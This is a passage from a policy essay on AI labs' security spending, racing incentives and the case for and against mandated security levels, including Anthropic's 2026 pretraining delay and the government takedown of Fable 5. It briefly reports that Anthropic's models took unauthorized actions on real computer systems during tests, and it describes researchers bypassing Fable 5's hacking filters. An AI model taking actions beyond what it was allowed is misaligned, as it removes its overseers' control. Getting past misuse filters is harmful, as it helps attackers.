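The bottom row counts all of the lab's loss from delay as a loss to society. Some of it is, since people get useful products later, but much of it is business that moves to a rival, which the public doesn't lose. The best level of spending for society in this example is therefore between $240 million and $490 million, at least six times what the racing lab would spend.

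Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added externalities to the model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). In the original model, for a wide range of formulas, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on security. The extension applies the same ceiling to the loss that everyone suffers, which raises the imaginary lab's ceiling from about $370 million to about $9.2 billion. Both ceilings are far above the best spending in the table, and Gordon, Loeb and Zhou acknowledge that other researchers have found cases where the 37 percent rule fails.

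The smooth curve is a doubtful assumption for an AI lab. Partly isolating a network may stop nobody, so a lab might have to spend a great deal before it reduces the risk from foreign intelligence services at all. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou also point out that the best amount to spend doesn't always rise with vulnerability. A firm can do better by protecting something moderately exposed than something so exposed that affordable measures barely help. Some experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A lab that agreed would have little financial reason to try to defend against one.

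But the argument depends mostly on the $48 billion figure, and nobody knows the real number. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), notes that there is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company causing great harm to society, unlike in the nuclear or electricity industries. Someone who expects a stolen model to do little public damage can accept the algebra and still conclude that labs already spend about the right amount on security.

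### Two labs and a common rule

The cost of delay depends on what competitors do, although the imaginary lab example treated it as a fixed $3. A small game can show this. Two labs each choose to be secure or lax. Each cell lists Lab A's result first, and higher numbers are better. These numbers are also invented.

| | Lab B is secure | Lab B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is secure** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
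| **Lab A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B is secure, Lab A gets 3 by being secure and 4 by being lax, because it releases sooner and takes customers. If Lab B is lax, Lab A gets 1 by being secure and 2 by being lax. Lab A is better off lax either way, and so is Lab B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both being secure. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions alone don't solve it. Promises to each other don't help much either, because neither lab can check the other's security.

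A binding rule can change the outcome by penalizing lax security. A lab gains one point by being lax, whatever the other lab does, so the expected penalty must exceed one point. If inspectors catch only half of the lax labs, the penalty for those caught must exceed two points. With a large enough penalty, each lab prefers to be secure and can expect the other to prefer it too. Mitch and colleagues also argue that common requirements weaken the competitive reason to skimp on security if firms trust that their peers face the same ones.

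In this game both labs should want the rule, since it raises each lab's payoff from 2 to 3. America's electricity companies behaved roughly this way. One careless utility can endanger a whole shared grid, and according to Mitch and colleagues, the industry's own standards body ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies did not fully follow it. The body then lobbied for legal powers to penalize such companies, which Congress granted in 2005. A lab that opposes every binding rule must either believe its payoffs differ from those in the table or doubt that the rule would work as described.

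One possible difference is who suffers from a theft. If a theft mainly hurts its victim and takes a further two points from any lax lab, laxity earns 2 against a secure rival and 0 against a lax one, while security still earns 3 and 1. Both labs then choose security without a rule, because the loss from theft replaces the fine. Theft of training methods may be closer to this case, since a lab that loses them loses part of its lead. Theft of weights by someone who wants to attack third parties is closer to the original game. A lab could therefore have good reasons of its own to guard its training methods and still guard its weights less than the public would like.

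A foreign competitor outside the rule also changes the payoffs. If complying slows both domestic labs and lets the foreign one take 1.5 points from each, both get 1.5 under the rule and would have been better off with lax security. This is the core of the argument that rules help China. But the foreign competitor may also be stealing from the labs. If it keeps up by copying them, better security slows it down, and the labs might gain more from that than they lose in speed.

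Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who had warned its board about theft, took this second view in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that a lab that accepts 10 percent slower progress for the sake of security may fall behind other American labs. He thought the country would still be better off if all of them accepted the slowdown, because 90 percent of full speed with a lead is worth more than full speed with everything stolen. The argument holds if security stops most of the theft, but a lab that slows down by 10 percent and still loses its secrets to China has gained nothing from the delay.

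### Where security slows the work

Hardware keys, access logs and prompt software updates, all on RAND's lists for SL1 and SL2, hardly affect how fast a lab can train a model, so the race is a poor excuse for lacking them. The measures that could delay a release come mostly at SL3 and above.

Limiting who can access the weights slows research. A researcher who wants to know why a model misbehaves may need to read its internal numbers, change some of them and run it again. At SL3, researchers can do this only through approved software. If the software doesn't support an experiment, somebody has to build the missing feature and get it certified first. This affects safety researchers more than most, because studying a model's inner workings takes deeper access than building a product on top of it. A lab can therefore have to choose between security and safety work even when it has no competitor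 to race.

Two-person approval is little trouble on a quiet afternoon, but it becomes expensive when a training run fails at three in the morning and the engineer on duty can't restart it alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Every idle hour costs $200,000, so a three-hour wait for a second person costs $600,000. A lab can shorten the wait by keeping two qualified people on duty around the clock, but it has to hire and pay them. Approval also becomes more of a burden when AI agents write code faster than people can review it.

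Engineers constantly download free software, look up error messages and send code to outside tools. These habits stop working on an isolated network, where each file has to pass through a checkpoint. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), Anthropic now requires "highly restricted" computing environments for training and running its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal.

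Screening slows hiring, and a lab that spends two months on background checks will lose some strong researchers to employers that can hire them sooner. Strict rules also shrink the pool, because some candidates will refuse repeated screening or limits on travel, and others will fail for reasons unrelated to espionage. The lab notices these losses right away but may never learn whether screening kept out a spy.

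Release also makes a model's weights harder to protect. During training, a lab can keep them in one or two places. To serve millions of users, it has to copy them to many data centers, often owned by cloud companies, where people the lab neither hired nor screened work near the machines. If each site had an independent 1 percent chance of losing the weights in a year, twenty sites would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one loss. Real sites share software and staff, so their risks are not independent and the true increase could be smaller, but a flaw in the shared software could expose all twenty at once.

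A popular release makes a model's weights harder to protect. Demand can jump within days, and the lab needs more chips from whoever has them. Each new site should pass a security review before it receives a copy of the weights, but customers are already waiting, and a rival with spare capacity will take them. Keeping the weights in a few well-guarded places would mean slower service or fewer users. A lab that races only to train a model doesn't have this problem until it decides to sell access.

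### What insiders have reported

Racing plausibly weakens security, but there is less direct evidence that it has done so at particular labs, and much of that evidence comes from people the public can't question.

Aschenbrenner gave the best-known insider account of security at the labs. His 2024 essays described labs that treated security as an afterthought, with little background checking, few barriers between teams, and researchers who discussed important secrets at San Francisco parties. His claims are more useful than most because he had worked at OpenAI and made them under his own name. But they describe the labs as he knew them up to early 2024, and OpenAI disputed his description of its security. He was also arguing for a much larger government role in building AI, and weak security at private labs strengthened his case.

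*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with security officials and data center operators. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the US government on AI risks, also visited a large technology company's data center with former special forces members. They heard of one attack on an American AI data center in which intruders stole intellectual property, and another that targeted a component whose failure would have shut the site for months. Their sources for both attacks were unnamed, so outsiders can't check these accounts. The Harrises also worried that companies were building data centers so quickly that some would never reach the security they later needed, because builders can't add certain protections afterwards. This worry links weak security to haste more directly than Aschenbrenner's description does, but it was a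 forecast.

Mitch and colleagues write that former employees have described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a desire not to slow progress toward more powerful systems. They cite a March 2024 *Time* article about an earlier Gladstone report, so this isn't independent confirmation. The article's headline was also about safety, a broader complaint than poor protection against theft. The RAND team conducted 17 interviews of its own in early 2025, but relatively few were with current lab employees, and the questions were mainly about which measures labs found hard and how government could help.

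Better evidence comes from people who spoke openly while they worked at the labs. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. The signatories wanted the option to buy time, partly to develop security measures. The number of signatures makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the complaint of a few disappointed people. Still, it is about the pace of AI development in general and doesn't describe any protection that a lab went without.

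In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it lacked adequate safeguards. Explaining the decision, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. This explanation did not flatter the company, and together with the clauses about rivals in the labs' own policies, it is the best evidence that competition affects what labs will promise.

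These accounts are weaker evidence of what labs do, because none includes an internal record of a lab considering a specific security measure, estimating the delay and going ahead without it. Young companies that grow very fast often have poor security even when nobody is racing them, because they hire engineers long before they hire security staff. Many AI researchers also came from universities, where people share ideas freely. Competition probably makes both problems worse, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

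### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model to improve security, which the two-lab game predicts a lab won't do. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so mainly to improve the security around the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

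Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in two competitive situations, and neither clearly existed in November, so this delay appears to have been voluntary. Anthropic is trying to improve its defenses before it has the new weights to protect, which makes sense because adding them is harder once hundreds of people already use the model.

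*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company had been operating with those flaws until it fixed them, though the number doesn't show how serious they were.

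Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the two decisions as one and describes the six weeks as a release delay. The decisions address different risks, since the filters guard against misuse by customers, not theft.

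Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway, so the pause would be part of a normal cycle. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. A third noted that OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn because of safety problems. If so, Anthropic lost less ground than the length of the delay suggests. Outsiders don't have Anthropic's original training schedule, so they can't tell whether the pause was already planned.

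Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is still doing research. Amodei says that smaller-scale work will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

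If a lab can take six weeks to strengthen its defenses and lose only a few days of progress, then delay sets labs back much less than they tend to imply, and the race is a weaker excuse for poor protection. Critics of Anthropic can also read this number as proof that the pause was mostly symbolic. But the estimate comes from a model of how AI research speeds up, not from a record of past delays, and it measures when dangerous abilities arrive, not when Anthropic can sell its next product. A product could be delayed by the full six weeks, and customers might leave.

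Amodei also announced an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment staff may use it right away, so a lab's defenders would get the best available tool two weeks before the teams they are trying to keep up with. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

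Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He wants the car to stop because he is worried about losing control of AI. Two weeks could still be quite useful to a security team that needs to fix a known vulnerability.

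### Can good security pay for itself?

Amodei argues that a lab can act responsibly without necessarily losing to competitors. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a good practice and attracts people who value it, which pushes competitors to copy it. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Other companies then become much more interested in the practice, he says, "almost without fail". He says something similar sometimes happens with customers. He concedes that commercial competition does drive a race to the bottom.

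Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but distrusts some of the evidence for it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so competitors may overestimate how much recruits care. His bigger objection is that Anthropic draws others into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward better practices. He thinks its best practices are still inadequate, which would make this a poor tradeoff. The objection applies to security because competitors who copied Anthropic's formal standard would adopt one that, since May 2025, has not covered the insiders most able to steal a model.

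Customers can't see how well a lab protects its weights, so they reward what they can see, such as certificates and a clean record in the news. They also care most about their own data. A bank that uses an AI model wants the lab to keep the bank's customer records private, but it loses little if a foreign government copies the model itself. Some security measures, such as hardware keys and good logs, protect both the records and the weights. Others, such as strict limits on how fast weights can leave a server, do almost nothing for the bank, so it has no reason to pay for them.

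The stronger commercial argument for security is that it helps labs avoid crises. According to *Fortune* reporter Nolan (2026), Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after its models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during tests, and OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security" and partly to the models' behavior. Although the incidents were not thefts, they show that poor controls can halt a training run at a time the lab didn't choose. An unplanned pause delays a lab at least as much as a planned one of the same length, and it also brings investigations and bad publicity.

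Investors seem to have taken the November delay calmly. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence against the view that investors always punish a lab for delaying, because it covers only one morning and Amodei was also proposing a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

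Suppose that delay costs the imaginary lab nothing, and that each dollar it spends on security brings back 50 cents in new customers and avoided trouble. The lab would raise its spending from $90 million to about $131 million, and its risk of a breach would fall from 5 percent to about 3.5 percent. It would have to get back 96 cents of every dollar to choose the $490 million that suits everyone. Commercial benefits that large are possible for cheap measures that customers notice, but very unlikely for the expensive protections against foreign intelligence services, which customers can't see and mostly don't need.

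A rule could change labs' incentives more directly. According to Johnson, Amodei favors blocking the training and release of new models until the matching safeguards exist, because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Under such a rule, a lab with strong security could train sooner than one with weak security, so labs in a hurry would have a reason to spend more on security. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that labs use for AI research. He agrees that government should be able to block a dangerous model, but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing these risks is still immature.

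## Why have labs opposed mandated levels, and how strong are their reasons?

Labs have mostly fought over which government makes the rules, whether officials can punish a lab before anything has gone wrong, whether a lab needs permission to release a model, and who is liable when somebody misuses one. They have seldom told lawmakers that they shouldn't have to guard their model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted a legal duty to keep weights secure, but their proposals to Congress don't specify how secure.

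### The lobbying record

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took very large amounts of computing power and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable precautions against unauthorized access, including by "advanced persistent threats", which are patient, well-funded hacking groups that often work for a state. The bill named no security level, but a developer that had prepared only for ordinary criminals would have struggled to show that its precautions were reasonable.

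OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California. He wanted "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". He objected to a state regulating frontier AI rather than to protecting weights. Meta's main objection was to liability, because a developer that gives its models away can't control what other people do with them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

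In July 2024, Anthropic asked California lawmakers to amend SB 1047 by dropping a planned state agency and sharply limiting the state's power to penalize developers before a catastrophe. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September. Waiting for harm before penalizing a lab is a poor way to enforce security requirements, because a stolen model may do its damage years later, in the hands of a criminal or a foreign government, and a prosecutor would have to trace that damage back to one lab's poor defenses.

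The European Union came closer to naming a level. Companies can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The third draft, from March 2025, asked signatories to meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final text, from July 2025, drops SL3 and asks each company to name the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, but the final text doesn't require companies to measure themselves against RAND's definition.

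The labs may have wanted that change, but the drafts alone don't prove they caused it, since the drafting had nearly a thousand participants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final code. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest, so it evidently didn't object to the security duty.

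In March 2025 the labs also sent the White House their ideas for a national AI plan. OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with a federal body, which would be their single point of contact with the government, in return for relief from state AI bills. Anthropic asked for help that a lab can't easily buy: faster security clearances for lab staff, classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies, and new technical standards for securing the places where labs train models.

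OpenAI and Anthropic published their most detailed proposals in June 2026. OpenAI released *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) in the week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) notes in a commentary with the same title. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) set out a rival plan.

| | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What a lab must protect | Unreleased model weights | Weights, the computers that train and run models, partners' access and internal development |
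| Against whom | Hackers and insiders | Outsiders and insiders, with protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise" |
| Security level named | None | None |
| Who checks | Outside auditors every year, and assessors certified by CAISI periodically | The lab tests its own defenses and reports to a federal agency, which can ask for detailed documents |
| Power to block a release | None; CAISI evaluates and recommends | Yes, with several options for limiting the agency |
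| State laws on the same risks | Congress should override them | Congress should leave them alone unless it passes a rigorous federal law |

Anthropic's proposed duty is broader, and in one respect it goes further than Anthropic's own formal standard. A law that required protection "robust to external and insider threats" would cover sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic removed from the scope of ASL-3 in May 2025. But Anthropic's proposal to Congress omits the security level that its own policy recommends to the industry for the most dangerous models, which is roughly SL4.

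The proposed penalties are weaker than the duty. Anthropic would let an agency seek fines from a lab that skips required evaluations, fails to publish a safety framework or doesn't report incidents. It also lists four violations that could justify blocking a model: missing reports, unsuitable evaluators, evaluators with too little time or access, and dangerous models in use. Poor security isn't on either list. A lab that honestly described its weak defenses might therefore face no penalty, although it would have to report a theft of weights within 15 days. OpenAI asks for enforceable consequences when a company fails its "transparency, reporting, and safety obligations". Those could include security, but Congress would decide.

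Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted one federal law to replace state AI laws, while Anthropic told Congress not to block them unless it passed a rigorous law of its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which looks at state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest failed and that "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. Lobbying may have shaped that outcome, but lawmakers may also have copied what labs already did because they knew it was feasible.

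### The highest levels cannot yet be built

If a law required SL5 throughout a lab before it could train its next model, and no lab could reach SL5, the law would ban the next model. People who would welcome that should argue for a ban openly. RAND's research supports the objection's premise that labs couldn't meet such a requirement, since even its 2026 design for an SL5 data center doesn't cover the research floor where labs make new models.

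SB 1047 and the draft EU code, the two texts that came closest to setting a level, both required much less than SL4. SB 1047 required reasonable precautions, and the draft code set its minimum at SL3. Most of the measures at SL1 to SL3 are products a lab can buy, policies it can write or practices it can start. RAND's experts disagreed widely about SL4, so a legislature that required it today would have to guess what it involves.

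A law could require SL3 now and the higher levels later, either by a set date or after a trigger such as a model that can automate AI research. This would also create customers for security products that don't exist yet. Suppliers currently have little reason to build SL4 hardware for a handful of labs that may never buy it. But the date could come before the technology is ready. The regulator would then have to halt the labs' work or grant exceptions, and labs that expected exceptions would have less reason to prepare. The lack of technology is a decisive reason not to require SL5 for a whole lab now, but it is almost no reason to avoid requiring SL3.

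### Fixed rules age fast

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that safety and security practices are at an early stage and that a law should set minimum standards while leaving room for change. RAND's scale shows how quickly details go out of date. Its SL1 list allows two weeks to install software updates, which was sensible against amateurs in 2024 but looks slow now that amateurs have AI agents to do the hacking.

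A detailed rule can also turn security into collecting evidence for an auditor. If an engineer finds a forgotten copy of the weights on an old server, that is a serious problem, but fixing it may come second to the work the rule requires if the rule doesn't mention old servers. Other industries have had this trouble with their own standards, to differing degrees.

Lawmakers can address much of this by specifying in the law which class of attacker labs must defend against and letting a technical body revise the security measures. Anthropic's proposal includes a similar mechanism, in which a federal agency would review at least once a year which developers the law covers and could update its guidance as models improve.

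A rule that specifies results stays useful over time but is hard to check. Any workable law will probably need to state the kind of attacker labs must defend against and require some specific measures, which somebody will have to keep current.

Flexibility also lets a lab weaken its own rules quickly, a drawback that labs mention less often. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to comply, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training without adequate safeguards. It may have had good reasons both times, but binding rules exist partly to stop a company from weakening its standards when a release is close and the pressure is greatest. The need for flexibility is therefore a good argument about how to write a rule, but a poor argument for leaving the rule to the labs.

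### Rules bind American labs and not Chinese ones

OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that American states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. If so, the rules would slow only American companies. This argument is fairly strong for many kinds of AI regulation.

The objection is weaker when applied to security because, as Aschenbrenner argued, stopping theft can preserve more of the American lead than the delay loses. It therefore holds only if Chinese labs gain little from theft or the required measures wouldn't stop it. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much Chinese labs have stolen. The Ding case shows that people working with Chinese companies have succeeded in copying files, but it doesn't show that any Chinese model is better as a result.

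A rival can also catch up without breaking in, by training its own model on another model's answers. This is called distillation, and locked servers and staff screening don't prevent it because the rival can collect the answers through ordinary accounts. Anthropic wants labs to report distillation attacks to the government and to each other, which suggests that it considers them a serious threat. If distillation accounts for most of what Chinese labs take, a costly SL4 rule would protect less of the American lead than its supporters expect.

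Government can reduce the one-sidedness in other ways. OpenAI asks for tighter export controls on advanced chips and wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that haven't had a recognized safety evaluation. Both would burden foreign developers too. On balance, the China argument supports choosing measures that stop theft while slowing the labs as little as possible. It supports no rule only if theft hardly matters, and the labs can't easily argue that while also asking the intelligence agencies for help against foreign spies.

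### Small firms would be shut out

Much of the cost of security is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that a decent program costs $20 million a year. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. A rule that applied to both would favor the larger company, which might be one reason for that company to support it.

Proposals for mandates usually exempt smaller developers by setting a threshold. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model would fall far below this threshold. SB 1047 also used a threshold, and when Newsom vetoed it, he objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

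His complaint is a better criticism of thresholds than the claim that they crush start-ups, because a company's revenue doesn't determine whether its model is worth stealing. A company with $400 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt from Anthropic's rule even if it had one of the best models in the world. Training also becomes more efficient over time. If efficiency triples each year, as RAND estimates, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would need about a twenty-seventh as many in three years. Anthropic expects this and suggests a threshold based on what a model can do.

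The rule could still affect small organizations indirectly. Anthropic would require outside evaluators, and anyone else with special access to a model without safeguards, to protect it in proportion to the danger. That is sensible, because a thief could steal the model from an evaluator instead of the lab, but many evaluators are small nonprofits. Labs could end up with fewer independent evaluators unless somebody pays for the evaluators' security or the labs let them work on site. Otherwise, a well-chosen threshold answers the objection, though the small companies it exempts are a harder problem.

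### Vetting would drive away foreign researchers

American labs employ many researchers who were born abroad. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so a law requiring a clearance for everyone near a frontier model would remove many of the people who build it. Some would take what they know to a foreign competitor, which is what the law is meant to prevent.

RAND's SL3 calls for screening, which differs from a citizenship test because a lab can screen a Canadian as well as an American. A strict rule covering only the 20 or fewer people who are allowed to copy the full weights would not affect most staff. A lab could build its access rules around those few jobs and let everyone else work through restricted software.

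The worry grows with the security level. To protect algorithmic secrets, the newer RAND scale uses compartments, travel restrictions and work in guarded rooms. These measures would affect far more people than rules about the weights, and the travel restrictions would be hardest on foreign researchers, who might be limited in visiting home. A foreign government can also put pressure on researchers' relatives who still live there, so even an honest screening process might treat some nationalities more harshly without a formal ban.

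The labs have a recent reason to distrust assurances that government would keep the rules narrow. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, including the company's own foreign employees inside the United States. Officials didn't need to find that any of those employees was a risk. The objection is therefore strong against any law that lets an agency judge people by nationality instead of individual risk, and fairly weak against one that specifies which jobs need screening and what the screening may consider.

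### Government lacks the expertise and gets hacked too

OpenAI writes that the immediate priority should be building CAISI's "technical expertise, operational capacity, and institutional credibility". It wants Congress to fund CAISI, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers before it takes on large new duties. Under OpenAI's plan, if CAISI missed the legal deadline for evaluating a model, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects labs from delays at an overloaded agency, but Congress could also weaken the rule without repealing it by underfunding CAISI.

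The US government has a poor record of keeping secrets. In a breach discovered in 2015, hackers took the background-check records of more than 20 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a hacking tool taken from the NSA. An agency that collected detailed security plans from every frontier lab would be an attractive target, because one break-in would reveal the weaknesses of all of them. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the plans at the labs and taking away only their conclusions.

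The objection leaves out that parts of the government already set security requirements for labs and check whether labs meet them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it to support secret projects. In June 2025 federal officials also authorized Claude for the most demanding class of unclassified government cloud work. Anthropic accepted these requirements because it wanted the contracts.

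Neither approval certifies that a foreign intelligence service couldn't steal the weights of Anthropic's commercial models. They do show that government can inspect a lab and that a lab can tolerate it, although 18 months is longer than most models stay at the frontier. Government also knows things that labs don't. OpenAI lists classified intelligence and cybersecurity expertise among the capabilities that "no private company can replicate". The objection justifies some delay in giving CAISI the whole job, but not an indefinite one, since an agency with no security duties has little reason to hire security specialists.

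### Powers granted for security can be used to control a company

If officials decide whether a lab is secure enough, they can use that power to threaten it. An official who wants lower prices, different politics or access to a model could find fault with the lab's defenses and offer to overlook the problem in exchange. Until 2026, American labs could present this only as a possibility. That year, federal officials used national security powers against Anthropic in two confrontations.

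#### Eighteen days offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong filters against hacking and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of trusted partners that used it to find and fix software flaws. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his company's researchers had found a way around Fable's filters.

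Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source at Anthropic saying that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. The source said officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Early that evening, a letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they were. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

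David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he refused (cited in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Other administration officials told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

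In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House also complains that Anthropic had earlier given access to Mythos to a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without any need for threats. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the Fable problem.

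Anthropic gave its own account that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to deal with the problem.

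Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the filters before and after the company improved them and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If those results are right, taking Fable offline kept almost nothing from attackers.

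That doesn't prove officials acted in bad faith. They had a warning from a credible company and about a day to judge it, and Anthropic did find something to fix. Its new filter blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The order also fit the problem poorly, because on paper it applied only to foreigners, and a weakness in a public model's filters is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one.

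The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export law as the likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. Officials had used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but none had been as broad as this one.

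The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned on July 1. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could restore the restrictions if Anthropic fell short. Anthropic thus ended up with security obligations that no legislature had voted on and that outsiders can't read in full.

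OpenAI was affected too. It limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the two episodes "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model. She and Representative Jay Obernolte had already drafted a bill that would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits twice a year.

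Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that the episode could also discourage labs from telling the government about their models. A security regime depends on labs admitting weaknesses early, but a lab that fears losing its main product within hours has a reason to investigate a weakness privately before reporting it.

#### The Pentagon dispute

The other confrontation began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

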